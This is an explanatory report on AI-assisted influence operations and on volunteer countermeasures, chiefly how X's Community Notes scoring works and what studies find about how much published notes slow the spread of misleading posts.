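# Can Volunteer Communities Counter Influence Operations Scaled by AI?

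## Influence operations, volunteer defenders and how reach is measured

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape what a target audience believes or does, usually while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and commercial firms run these operations, mostly on social media and through websites that pose as news outlets or research institutes. Platforms and governments employ staff to find and remove them. Many volunteers also publicly correct misleading posts, ridicule propaganda and trace fake accounts. Generative AI has made false content and fake people much cheaper to produce, and it is unclear whether volunteers can keep up.

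### What separates an operation from ordinary misinformation

Misinformation is false content, regardless of who posts it or why. Someone who sincerely shares a false claim about a vaccine spreads misinformation without taking part in an influence operation, but an influence operation can use largely accurate material. Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what coordinated campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political speech if it came from real supporters. Facebook instead acted on behavior, targeting campaigns that hid which organization ran them, made themselves look more popular or trustworthy than they were, or evaded enforcement.

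A Russian operation built around a fake "International Burke Institute" fits that description. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that, of 36 sampled articles that the institute's website linked to its experts, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, and many were genuine academic work. The borrowed articles made the institute's own "sovereignty index", which flattered Russia, look more credible. A fact-checker would have found little wrong with them apart from the bylines. OpenAI also banned accounts, probably Chinese, that posted comments blaming AI data centers for rising electricity prices, a subject of legitimate public argument. Material like this may contain few errors to correct, so it is more useful to publish who is behind it.

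Definitions differ on borderline cases. *The complex web in memetic warfare* (Munk, Mahoney and colleagues) limits the term to actors who target people outside their legal control, which excludes a government that deceives its own citizens. Gleicher counted that case among the most egregious, and the broader sense is more useful here. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, proposed grading operations by the transparency of their origins, the quality of their content and what they call on people to do, which would make concealment a matter of degree.

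The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, involving 10,500 websites and social media channels. Among the roughly 3,000 most active channels, only 9.5% were openly official or state-controlled. The EEAS warns that its sample is not representative. For example, 88% of the content it found was on X, partly because X's data is easier to obtain than other platforms' data.

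### Volunteer communities

A volunteer community is decentralized when anyone can join, nobody gives orders and nobody gets paid. The North Atlantic Fella Organization (NAFO), which formed in May 2022 to support Ukraine online, comes close to fitting this definition. Munk and colleagues describe it as a loose network whose members contribute when they have time. Other communities are only partly decentralized. On X, for example, volunteers write and rate notes, but the company sets the scoring rule that determines which notes appear.

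This way of organizing has drawbacks. No one can assign volunteers to a dull but damaging campaign, so they tend to work on whatever is already drawing attention. Open membership also lets the people running influence operations join.

Volunteers also coordinate, and many use pseudonyms, so they can look like an influence operation from outside. But an influence operation hides who directs and pays for it, which is different from a NAFO member using a nickname to hide a name. Where to draw the line is still a political question as well as a technical one, and Munk and colleagues themselves write that influence campaigns run in both directions in the war over Ukraine.

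Volunteers make three main kinds of effort:

- Crowdsourced notes are short, sourced corrections that a user or an AI proposes and that appear under a post if enough raters approve. A rater is a volunteer who judges whether a proposed note is helpful. X calls its version Community Notes.
- Counter-speech consists of public replies, memes or posts meant to rebut, ridicule or drown out hostile content. NAFO is best known for this.
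- Debunking and exposure means checking claims, linking fake accounts or websites to a common operator, and publishing the findings for other users, journalists and platforms.

### The stages of an operation

*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides online operations into a chain of ten links, beginning with acquiring assets such as email addresses and accounts. Breaking any one link can disrupt at least part of an operation, so volunteers do not have to counter every link. For volunteers' purposes, four stages are enough: operators make content, seed it, amplify it, and try to get real people or media to pick it up.

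A Russian operation in Latin America, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", went through most of this sequence. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the operators ran a supposed think tank called the Social Research Center, led by Mia Clark, an AI persona (an account or identity that AI maintains while posing as a person). The center's local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these employees produced much of the center's output as original research.

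Volunteers can see little of an influence operation while its operators are still producing material. OpenAI inferred who controlled the center from reports on wages, hiring and firing that the operators had drafted in ChatGPT, which no outsider could access. But outsiders can sometimes detect an operation from its public front. Anyone with a search engine could have checked the Burke Institute's articles for copying.

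Seeding produces public content that people can examine. A TikTok video falsely claimed that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. A fake audio clip had the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, another clip had a water company employee warning that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. Debunkers can investigate these claims, and note writers can attach corrections where the platform allows them.

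Amplification means repeating the material until it looks popular. OpenAI found accounts that resembled everyday users but mainly posted the Burke Institute's articles. Volunteer bot trackers look for patterns like this, and counter-speech happens in the replies under such posts. Volunteers can also do harm there. Nimmo and Hutchins mention Spamouflage, a Chinese network whose posts typically drew no engagement from anyone outside the operation, and mocking an account with no audience may give it one. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026) write in *Maps Without Destinations?* that a fast response can neutralize a hostile story or give it visibility it would never have achieved, while silence can let the story take hold.

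Pickup by news outlets matters most for reach. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that campaigns placing stories in established media appeared to reach wider audiences than those relying on fake social media accounts. Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’* reports that an earlier Russian fabrication, that Ukraine's first lady had spent $1,000,000 on Cartier jewelry, ran on a Nigerian news site and others in Africa. Once news outlets have run a story, a correction has to reach editors and officials as well as ordinary users. In the Dark Clark case, professionals did that work. The fact-checking outlet Lupa Media reported on the Ecuador video, and Bolivia's government issued a denial about the water.

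AI makes it cheaper to produce content and to create the fake people who appear to post it. The EEAS found AI in 147 (27%) of its 2025 incidents, up from 41 incidents in 2024, though much of the material was poor and drew little engagement. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect AI personas to bring a larger change, because one operator could run thousands of them and make it look as if many unrelated people agree.

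### Measures of success

Reach is how many people see or pass on a piece of content, and platforms measure it with views, reposts and similar counts. Researchers can measure a post's spread after volunteers intervene, its spread over its whole life, or the reach of the entire campaign. These measures can give very different results for the same volunteer effort.

In a hypothetical campaign, 100 posts repeat the same false story. Without intervention, each post would get 10,000 views, for a total of 1,000,000. Volunteers get notes onto five of the posts. Each note appears once its post has 6,000 views and halves the spread from then on, so the post gains 2,000 more views instead of 4,000.

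| What the researcher counts | Without notes | With notes on five posts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of a noted post after the note appears | 4,000 | 2,000 | −50% |
| Views of a noted post over its whole life | 10,000 | 8,000 | −20% |
| Views of the whole campaign | 1,000,000 | 990,000 | −1% |

The reduction in a campaign's total views is the product of coverage (the share of misleading posts that receive a published note), the share of views that come after the note, and the cut in those later views. Here that is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01, a 1% loss that the operators can recover by publishing one more post. Notes on all 100 posts would cut total views by 20%, and a 50% cut would require a note on every post from its first minute.

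The result assumes that views are spread evenly, but real audiences usually concentrate on a few posts. If the five noted posts had drawn 100,000 views each and the other 95 had shared the remaining 500,000, the same notes would have prevented 100,000 views, or 10% of the total. Exposing the network can prevent views without a correction on any post. If a bot tracker showed that one operator controlled all 100 accounts, and the platform removed them when the campaign had received half its views, that would prevent the other 500,000.

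Outsiders rarely have the view counts for a whole operation, so investigators often use a coarser measure, Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020. It ranks operations in six categories by how far they spread. A Category One operation stays in one community on one platform. A Category Three operation reaches several communities on several platforms, a Category Four operation gets into mainstream media, and a Category Five operation is amplified by celebrities or politicians. A Category Six operation leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence. OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the low end of Category Three and Dark Clark in Category Five.

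The ranking does not track audience size very well. OpenAI gave a Four to an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of invented journalists, although Johnson notes that the stories often drew few comments or reactions. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek virality but misses those that use fake personas to build relationships inside a community. Such an operation could stay in a low category for years while building those relationships.

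View counts also don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin argue that influence should be measured by comparing what people do after exposure with what they would have done without it. They cite a 2018 review by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have close to zero average effect on candidate choice in US general elections. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, though they add that the campaign also aimed to sow distrust. Volunteers who cut an operation's reach may therefore prevent less harm than view counts suggest, but they may also prevent more, since a message that few people see can still matter if it comes through someone they trust.

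The remaining measure is the operator's costs, which may be the most relevant one for assessing the effect of exposing operations. The EEAS judges that exposure alone does not stop operations but raises their political and operational costs, for instance by discouraging advertisers and commercial partners. Evidence on this is thin because operators do not publish their budgets.

### Kinds of evidence

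Most studies of volunteer efforts compare posts that received some intervention with posts that did not, to test whether the intervention caused any difference. The reliability of the result depends mainly on how posts ended up in each group.

Correlation alone can't show whether notes reduce sharing. If posts get fewer reposts in the day after a note appears than in the day before, the note may be responsible, but most posts slow down with age anyway. Comparing noted posts with unnoted ones can instead hide a real effect, because people tend to notice and correct posts that are already popular. Noted posts might therefore spread further than the rest even if every note reduced sharing. Researchers can adjust for age, popularity and other differences, but only those they have thought of and can measure.

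In a natural experiment, a rule or accident, rather than the researcher, splits similar cases into groups. A platform creates one when it publishes only notes that score above a threshold. Posts whose notes score just above the threshold are probably comparable to posts whose notes score just below it, so a difference in how far the posts later spread suggests that publishing the note had an effect. This conclusion depends on the posts being comparable, and it applies most directly to notes near the threshold.

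A researcher running a randomized trial, usually with the platform's help, randomly chooses which posts show a note or which users see it. With enough cases, this balances popularity, topic, timing and unrecorded factors between the groups, so the remaining difference is the effect of the note. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin cite a 2012 study by Robert Bond and colleagues, covering 61 million Facebook users, which found that social messages during the 2010 US elections influenced actual voting.

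A randomized trial, though, measures only the effect of what it randomizes. If posts are randomly assigned to carry notes, the trial shows how notes affect those posts, but not whether the operators wrote replacements or readers saw the same story elsewhere. Testing the effect on whole campaigns would require repeatedly assigning volunteers to some campaigns and keeping them away from others, while the operators changed their methods. Most of what is known about whole campaigns comes from case reports like those of OpenAI and the EEAS, which cover only detected operations and have no comparison group.

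## How a crowdsourced note is written, rated and published

Crowdsourced notes are the easiest volunteer effort to study because X publishes the code that scores them and the ratings behind each score. Anyone can rerun the calculation to see why a note did or did not appear.

Twitter, as X was then called, launched the program in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, by Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), covers its first four years. At first the pilot selected the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, but contributors tended to approve notes from their own political side and reject notes from the other. The company therefore switched to a bridging algorithm, which scores notes higher when people who usually disagree approve of them. Users worldwide have seen the selected notes under posts since December 2022, according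 to *Beyond Community Notes* by Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues (2026).

### From proposal to publication on X

To join, a user needs six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and no record of breaking the platform's rules. New contributors can only rate notes. Each contributor has a Rating Impact score, which starts at zero, rises when their rating of a note matches the status the note eventually gets, and falls when it doesn't. They may write notes once their score reaches five. When Twitter announced this rule in 2022, it said contributors whose notes were repeatedly rated unhelpful could temporarily lose the right to write. Since July 2025, X has also let AI note writers propose notes, which human volunteers then rate.

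Suppose a post passes off old war footage as last night's attack. A contributor who recognizes the footage marks the post as misleading and writes a sentence or two explaining the problem, usually with a link to evidence. About 80% of the English-language notes in Mohammadi and colleagues' data contain at least one link. Research they cite found that including a source makes a note 2.33 times as likely to be published. Ordinary users can also request a note, and when enough of them do, X alerts the contributors whose earlier notes have done best. X says its own teams cannot edit notes.

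At this point only other contributors can see the note, and its status is Needs More Ratings. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X recalculates the scores every hour. A note that scores high enough becomes Currently Rated Helpful, and X publishes it for everyone who sees the post. One that scores low enough becomes Currently Rated Not Helpful.

A note that passes every test spends a short time in a preview state before the public sees it, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). X uses waiting periods like this to collect more ratings on provisionally helpful notes, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), which was written partly by people who work on Community Notes at X. After publication, the note can still disappear or return as new ratings come in. X permanently locks a note's status two weeks after its creation, so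 a note still waiting for ratings at that point stays unpublished.

### The scoring formula

The bridging algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. It then fits a model that predicts each rating from four terms:

> predicted rating = global average + rater's generosity + note score + (rater's viewpoint score × note's viewpoint score)

- The global average is the typical rating across all raters and notes.
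- A rater's generosity is how far above or below that average the person tends to rate.
- The viewpoint scores place every rater and every note on one line of disagreement, with zero in the middle. Two scores with the same sign give a positive product, so the predicted rating rises when rater and note are on the same side and falls when they are on opposite sides.
- The note score is the part of a note's approval that its raters' habits and viewpoints do not explain.

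The viewpoint scores come entirely from past ratings, not from anyone labeling raters as left or right. Two people who approve of the same notes end up with similar scores.

The program estimates all of these numbers together, about nine million for some 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. It chooses the values that minimize the total squared gap between predicted and actual ratings plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each note score, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint score. When either score could explain a note's approval, the program therefore attributes most of it to viewpoint.

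In a simplified example, the global average and the rater's generosity add up to 0.2 for every rater. Raters in Camp A have a viewpoint score of +0.5, and raters in Camp B have −0.5. Each note already has many ratings.

| How the camps rate the note | Note score | Note's viewpoint score |
|---|---|---|
| Both say helpful | 0.80 | 0 |
| A says helpful, B says not helpful | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| A says helpful, B has not rated it | 0.36 | 0.89 |
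| Both say somewhat helpful | 0.30 | 0 |

For the note that splits the camps, the model predicts a rating of 0.2 + 0.3 + (0.5 × 1.0) = 1 from Camp A and 0.2 + 0.3 − (0.5 × 1.0) = 0 from Camp B. Both match the actual ratings. Another thousand approvals from Camp A would leave the note score at 0.30, because the viewpoint term already accounts for them.

If Camp B has not rated the note, the ratings alone cannot show whether the note is good or just appeals to Camp A. The penalties determine how the 0.8 to be explained is split, with 0.44 going to viewpoint and 0.36 to the note score. In a majority vote, this note would have had unanimous support.

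X publishes a note only if its note score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and its helpful ratings outnumber its unhelpful ones by a minimum margin. The viewpoint limit rules out notes that appeal mainly to one side. X also runs checks outside this formula, including one for groups of accounts that rate together. In the example, only the note that both camps rated helpful would pass. The note rated only by Camp A comes within 0.04 of the required note score but fails the viewpoint test by a wide margin.

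### Notes that lack only ratings

The penalty on note scores has another effect, which is that a note with few ratings cannot score highly even if everyone likes it. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty works like nine extra ratings of zero approval attached to every new note. In a simplified form:

> note score = r × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and r is the average approval left in them after the model subtracts the global average, the raters' generosity and the effect of viewpoint. As k grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the note score approaches r. With five ratings and an r of 0.8, the note score is only 0.29. The number of ratings a note needs to reach 0.40 rises steeply as r falls:

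| Average remaining approval (r) | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.42 | 180 |
| 0.40 or less | No number is enough |

The rule makes it harder for a few friends, or a few lucky early ratings, to get a note published. But it also holds back notes that raters like. Laprevotte reimplemented X's main scorer and found 529,847 unpublished notes that met every requirement except the note score. Of these, 178,783 (34%) already had a high enough average approval and would have passed if they had received more ratings of the same quality.

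Laprevotte examined the 152,749 of these notes that were at least 180 days old. After the first day, 44% received no further ratings from raters whose votes count, and after the third day 69% received none. Contributors had moved on to newer posts or had never seen the note. Since late 2025, X has run a second scorer that can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main scorer has evaluated them, so these thresholds no longer apply to every note.

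Because the note score is an average, a favorable rating can also lower it. A note with 18 ratings and an r of 0.6 scores 0.4004 and just passes. Suppose another rater had called it helpful before X ran the calculation, but that rater approves of most notes, leaving only 0.3 of the approval after the subtraction. The note would have scored 0.397 and not yet have passed.

### How many notes are published

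Selvam and colleagues counted 1.85 million notes on X up to January 2025. Of these, 7.9% were rated helpful, 4.0% were rated not helpful, and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Mohammadi and colleagues, with a somewhat smaller dataset for nearly the same period, found that 8.3% were published. Laprevotte puts the share at 9%. A study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, reported by Fortune (2025), found that more than 90% of notes never appeared and that thousands had no ratings.

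X leaves about nine notes unpublished for every one it publishes, partly because it shows at most one note per post. When several contributors write about the same post, most of their notes cannot appear. Many notes also argue that a post needs no correction. Mohammadi and colleagues placed 104,930 English-language notes in a category made up largely of comments on the notes program itself, often beginning with "NNN", for "Note Not Needed". One account, apparently automated, wrote 33,186 notes, mostly about cryptocurrency scams. The 178,783 notes that lacked only ratings are a better guide than the total number of unpublished notes to how many worthwhile notes the threshold holds back, though a high r doesn't guarantee that a note is accurate.

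The share of posts that receive a published note matters more for countering an influence operation than the share of notes that are published. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note received a published one, and they cite an earlier estimate of 9%. The share among all misleading posts must be lower still, because many never attract a proposed note. Published notes appeared after an average delay of 26 hours.

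A post can attract many notes without any of them being published. The post with the most notes in the data is Donald Trump's from August 25, 2023, which showed his mugshot with the caption "Election Interference, Never Surrender!" Contributors wrote 90 notes on it, and none had been published when Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their study. They suggest that competing notes may split the available ratings.

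Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) argue in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that the formula also makes agreement least likely on the most divisive subjects. Figures collected by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, are consistent with this argument. Its March 2026 advisory opinion, *Community Notes*, cites one study of misleading posts on X for which contributors had proposed accurate notes. For 74% of the posts, users never saw those notes. At the height of the 2024 riots in Southport, England, five prominent accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts, one of which received a note.

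Influence operations often work on existing political arguments, so they are likely to attract fewer notes than someone selling a fake cancer cure. However, the low publication rate may be partly deliberate. The Oversight Board cites studies indicating that requiring agreement across viewpoints also works as a quality threshold, which limits the visibility of partisan or weakly sourced notes but means fewer notes are published overall.

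### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Meta, TikTok and YouTube all say they built their systems on X's algorithm, according to Lloyd and colleagues, but the systems differ in who takes part and how much the companies disclose. On TikTok, which calls its version Footnotes, volunteers both write and rate the notes. YouTube lets users write notes but pays third parties to rate them, so volunteers have no say in which notes appear.

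Meta's system covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes*, a page of rules updated in September 2026, requires each note to link to a source. Raters can mark a note as helpful or not helpful, and a contributor's ratings begin to count after the tenth rating. Meta locks a note's status two weeks after the note is published, while X locks it two weeks after the note is created. Meta does not accept notes from AI note writers, but contributors may use AI to help them write.

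Meta publishes notes only in the United States. It is testing the system in 16 Latin American countries, including Ecuador and Bolivia, where the Dark Clark operation spread its fabrications. Meta has ended its professional fact-checking program in the United States and says it will do the same in the test countries once it is confident that notes are working.

Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* (2025) quotes a September 2025 post in which Meta executive Guy Rosen wrote that more than 70,000 contributors had written over 15,000 notes, of which 6% were published. That is roughly 900 notes across three of the world's largest platforms. The 6% is the best-known figure for Meta, and the Oversight Board repeats it, but outsiders have no way to check it.

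Only X publishes its code and data. Meta has disclosed that it uses the same general method, but it told the Board that it could not say exactly how many helpful ratings a note needs, because the algorithm is more complex than a fixed count. Meta also told the Board that it plans to release data comparable to X's, but as of September 2026 it was still working out how best to share information about the program. Researchers therefore know far more about X's notes than about other platforms' notes, and findings from X may not carry over to platforms that have different users and spread posts differently.

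### When agreement is a poor guide to accuracy

A note gets a high score when people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. This is reasonable evidence that the note is accurate if the raters are honest and judge independently. An influence operation can break both conditions by running accounts that pretend to disagree. For that reason, the Oversight Board recommends that Meta, at least at first, keep notes out of countries with a history of large-scale disinformation networks.

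Even honest raters are not entirely independent. On X, contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the notes' eventual status. This rewards careful raters but also gives everyone a reason to guess how others will rate. A small group of contributors also produces a disproportionate share of all ratings.

The formula allows for only one main line of disagreement because each rater and each note has a single viewpoint score. It finds whichever division best explains past ratings, which may not be the one that matters most in a country's politics. An expert who advised the Oversight Board described a country where politics divides liberals from conservatives, but contributors' ratings depend more on whether a post supports a particular soccer star. The formula would then treat agreement between that player's fans and critics as agreement across the political divide.

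The Board's more serious concern is about minorities. If two large groups disagree about most things but share a prejudice against a third, a note expressing that prejudice could win approval from both and be published. The third group might have too few raters to prevent it. Using more than one viewpoint score could help in principle, but most notes have few ratings, and the extra scores would have to be estimated from the same data. Some of the Board's experts replied that the algorithm was meant only to find limited areas of agreement, not to represent every division in a society.

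Language also divides raters. X's contributors have written notes in 103 languages, but only about 16% of them have written in more than one. According to submissions to the Oversight Board, notes in languages other than English are much less likely to be rated or published. An operation aimed at speakers of a smaller language may therefore face very few people who can propose a note, and even fewer who can rate it.

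Finally, notes depend on other people's work. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study which found that one in twenty notes refers explicitly to professional fact-checkers, with a higher share on sensitive topics. The Oversight Board warns that cutting support for fact-checkers would leave contributors with fewer reliable sources, especially in countries with little independent media. Influence operations can also create sources. A note writer could in good faith cite an article that the Iranian operation placed under an invented journalist's name, and a rater who followed the link would find a real news site.

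## How much a published note slows a misleading post

Once a note is published on a misleading post, the post gets roughly half as many new reposts as it otherwise would. Over the post's whole life, the note reduces reposts by only about 12% to 21%, because most reposts happen before the note appears. Most misleading posts never get a note, so notes probably reduce reposts of misleading content as a whole by no more than a few percent. The evidence on individual notes is strong, since several large studies with different methods agree, but all of it comes from X.

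### Reposts, likes and views after a note appears

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts on which contributors proposed notes between March and June 2023. X published notes on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a blend of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, weighted to match the noted post's views, likes, replies and reposts up to the moment its note appeared. They used the blend's later growth to estimate how the post would have spread without the note.

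| Measure | Change in growth over the 48 hours after the note | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

Once a note was attached, posts drew an estimated 13.5% fewer views and 46.1% fewer reposts than they would have without it. The average noted post ended up with about 2.73 million views instead of an estimated 2.89 million. For an operation that mainly wants people to see its material, the drop in views matters more than the drop in reposts. Some later viewers also read the note, but Slaughter and colleagues point out that seeing a false claim can make people more likely to agree with it later, even if they doubted it at first.

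Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) studied a larger sample of 237,180 English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024 in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*. They paired each post that had a published note with a similar post that had none, and compared how reposts changed in the two groups around the time of the note, a method called difference-in-differences. If reposts of noted posts fell from 100 an hour to 20 while reposts of the paired posts fell from 100 to 50, the method would estimate that the note cut reposts by 60%, from 50 to 20. The actual estimate was 61.2%. The cut grew from 36.3% in the first hour after the note to 67.4% in the twelfth. X's published recommendation code contains no penalty for noted posts, so Chuai and colleagues attribute the change to users who decided not to share.

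Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts*, compared 575 posts on X whose notes scored just above the threshold for publication with 711 whose notes scored just below it. The posts with published notes received 49.1% fewer reposts. The researchers also formed 1,700 pairs of posts that had spread almost identically until one of them received a note. The noted posts then received another 594 reposts on average, 52.4% fewer than the expected 1,250.

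Posts with published notes may differ from posts without them in ways that affect how much people share them. For example, raters may withhold approval when a post is only slightly misleading, and people might go on sharing such a post anyway. Slaughter and colleagues checked this by limiting the comparison to posts whose unpublished notes had scored highly, and the results barely changed. When they reran the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, they found no effect in that hour. Renault's comparison around the threshold addresses the same problem in another way. All three researchers on Renault's study also worked on Chuai's larger one, so those two are not fully independent, but Slaughter's team is separate.

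The two studies' estimates, 46% and 61%, differ mostly because they cover different periods. For the four months that both studies cover, Slaughter and colleagues report that Chuai's monthly estimates ran from 45.6% to 55.2%, close to their own figure. Chuai and colleagues found that notes have become more effective since 2022, perhaps because contributors now write them faster.

X also ran a randomized test during the pilot, in which users who could see notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post. Renault and colleagues advise caution because X ran the test itself and did not release the data. The figure is lower than 46%, but it describes single decisions, whose effects compound as a post spreads. If everyone who sees a noted post is 30% less likely to repost it, reposts by people who saw the original fall by 30%. Reposts by people who saw it only through one of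 those reposts fall by 51%, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Consistent with this, Slaughter and colleagues found that noted posts traveled through shorter chains of people than other posts that grew by the same amount.

Chuai and colleagues also estimated that notes had a larger effect on people who had never interacted with the post's author (a 68.2% cut) than on people who had (58.6%). Left-leaning and right-leaning users responded almost identically. The effect was weaker, though still large, for political and health posts and for accounts with many followers. In Slaughter's data, the cut was 37.9% for posts with only text and 45.6% to 50.7% for posts with images or video. Some of the largest effects were on posts that note writers said used altered media, which is encouraging for countering AI-generated fakes. However, these are correlations, and other differences between the posts may explain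 them.

### The cost of delay

How much a note reduces a post's total reposts depends on what share of them is still to come when the note appears. If 80% of reposts come before the note, a 46% cut in the remaining 20% reduces the total by 0.20 × 0.46 = 9.2%. If only 50% come before the note, the same cut reduces the total by 23%.

Notes often appear after most of the reposting has happened. Renault and colleagues found that a typical post gets half of its reposts within five hours and 80% within 16, while notes took an average of 15.5 hours to appear. They still estimate that notes reduce reposts over a post's whole life by 16 to 21%, because notes arrive sooner on the posts that most people see.

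Slaughter and colleagues split their noted posts into four equal groups by how long the note took. Dividing the cut in total reposts by the cut in later reposts gives the approximate share of reposts that were still to come:

| Time until the note appeared | Reposts still to come | Cut in those reposts | Cut in total reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 50% | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 28% | 44.1% | 12.3% |
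| 23 to 47 hours | 11% | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 2% | 6.2% | 0.1% |

A late note therefore prevents less spread, because less remains to be prevented and the note stops a smaller share of it. In the slowest group, the note appears to have increased later views by 13.6% and later replies by 27.0%, although likes and reposts still fell. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that a note can draw attention to a post that people had stopped looking at.

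Chuai and colleagues reached similar conclusions. Posts that eventually received a note got half of their first 36 hours' reposts in about six hours, and only 13.5% of published notes had appeared by then. The median wait for a note was 18.1 hours, and the average was 62.9 hours because some notes came extremely late. Overall, notes prevented 14.9% of reposts. In a simulation where every note appeared two hours after its post, that figure rose to 52.3%. The researchers could not detect a reduction in reposts from notes that appeared after more than 24 hours.

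Users usually post a correction long before a note appears. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) covers 2.2 million direct comments on 1,841 misleading posts. On 99.4% of these posts, a user posted a fact-checking comment before a contributor created the note. Part of the delay therefore comes before rating starts, while the correction sits among the replies, where few readers will find it. X has since changed its rules to publish some notes sooner, so the delays from 2023 and 2024 may overstate today's.

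### Why an earlier study found no effect

In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) examined posts from July 2021 to April 2023. X made published notes visible to all US users in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December. The researchers found no evidence that misleading posts collected fewer reposts and likes after those dates than before. A second test, which compared posts on either side of the publication threshold, also showed no reduction.

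This does not contradict the later findings, and three of the roll-out study's four authors later worked on the study of 237,180 posts. The roll-out study used each post's final totals. A note that halves later reposts may lower the final total by only about a tenth, and a difference of that size is easy to miss when some posts get a few reposts and others get many thousands. Renault and colleagues make the related criticism that final totals cannot show how a post was spreading before and after its note.

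After the roll-out, contributors also wrote more notes on posts from verified accounts with many followers. Those posts spread further anyway, which could hide a real reduction. The data also end four months after the worldwide launch, when notes were less effective than they later became. In their 2026 study of spread, Chuai and colleagues consider their small early effects consistent with the roll-out result.

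### Deletions and what authors post next

Some authors delete a post once a note appears under it. In Renault and colleagues' data, authors deleted 15.8% of posts whose notes scored just above the threshold and 8.6% of those just below, which makes deletion roughly 80% more likely. In their study of spread, Chuai and colleagues report that a published note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Starting from a deletion rate of 8.6%, a 94.3% increase in the odds gives a rate of 15.5%, very close to the 15.8% in Renault and colleagues' data.

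The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a later analysis of 264,600 posts from mid-2024 and early 2025, again comparing posts just above and just below the threshold. Users were 32% more likely to delete their post when the note on it was public. It is unclear why this is so far below the earlier figure of 80%, though users may have grown used to notes. The researchers attribute the deletions to worry about reputation, and found that verified users were particularly quick to delete.

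Because deletion ends a post's spread, Slaughter's figures best describe posts that stay online, and Renault and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound. Notes probably reduce spread a little more than these studies measured.

Users do not seem to become more careful after a note appears on one of their posts. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared, or over the equivalent period for matched accounts. After a first published note, the number of original posts changed by −0.1%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. The researchers also classified posts with a GPT model and found no significant overall change in misleading posts.

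The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material beforehand reacted differently, publishing 10.2% more posts after the note than comparable accounts did. Their misleading posts increased by 8.3%, which the researchers call only suggestive. The researchers found this pattern in only one of the 14 account characteristics they tested, which would normally be a reason for doubt, but the result survived a statistical correction for the number of tests. About 36% of the corrected accounts had notes on more than one post, and these accounts received 76% of all corrections. If such accounts respond to a note by posting more, they may regain part of the audience they lost because of it.

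### From one post to all misleading posts

Notes reduce the total spread of misleading posts by roughly the reduction over a noted post's whole life multiplied by coverage, the share of misleading posts that get a published note. Coverage is the least certain number in the calculation because nobody has a complete list of misleading posts on X. Slaughter and colleagues state that they cannot estimate coverage.

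The share of misleading posts that get a published note is usually estimated from posts with at least one proposed note. Mohammadi and colleagues put this share at 13.55%. Multiplying it by Slaughter's 11.6% reduction in reposts gives a 1.6% reduction across all posts with a proposed note. The same calculation with the view figure gives a 0.7% reduction in views. Both results assume that noted posts spread as far as the others. If they spread three times as far, the reduction in reposts would be 3.7%.

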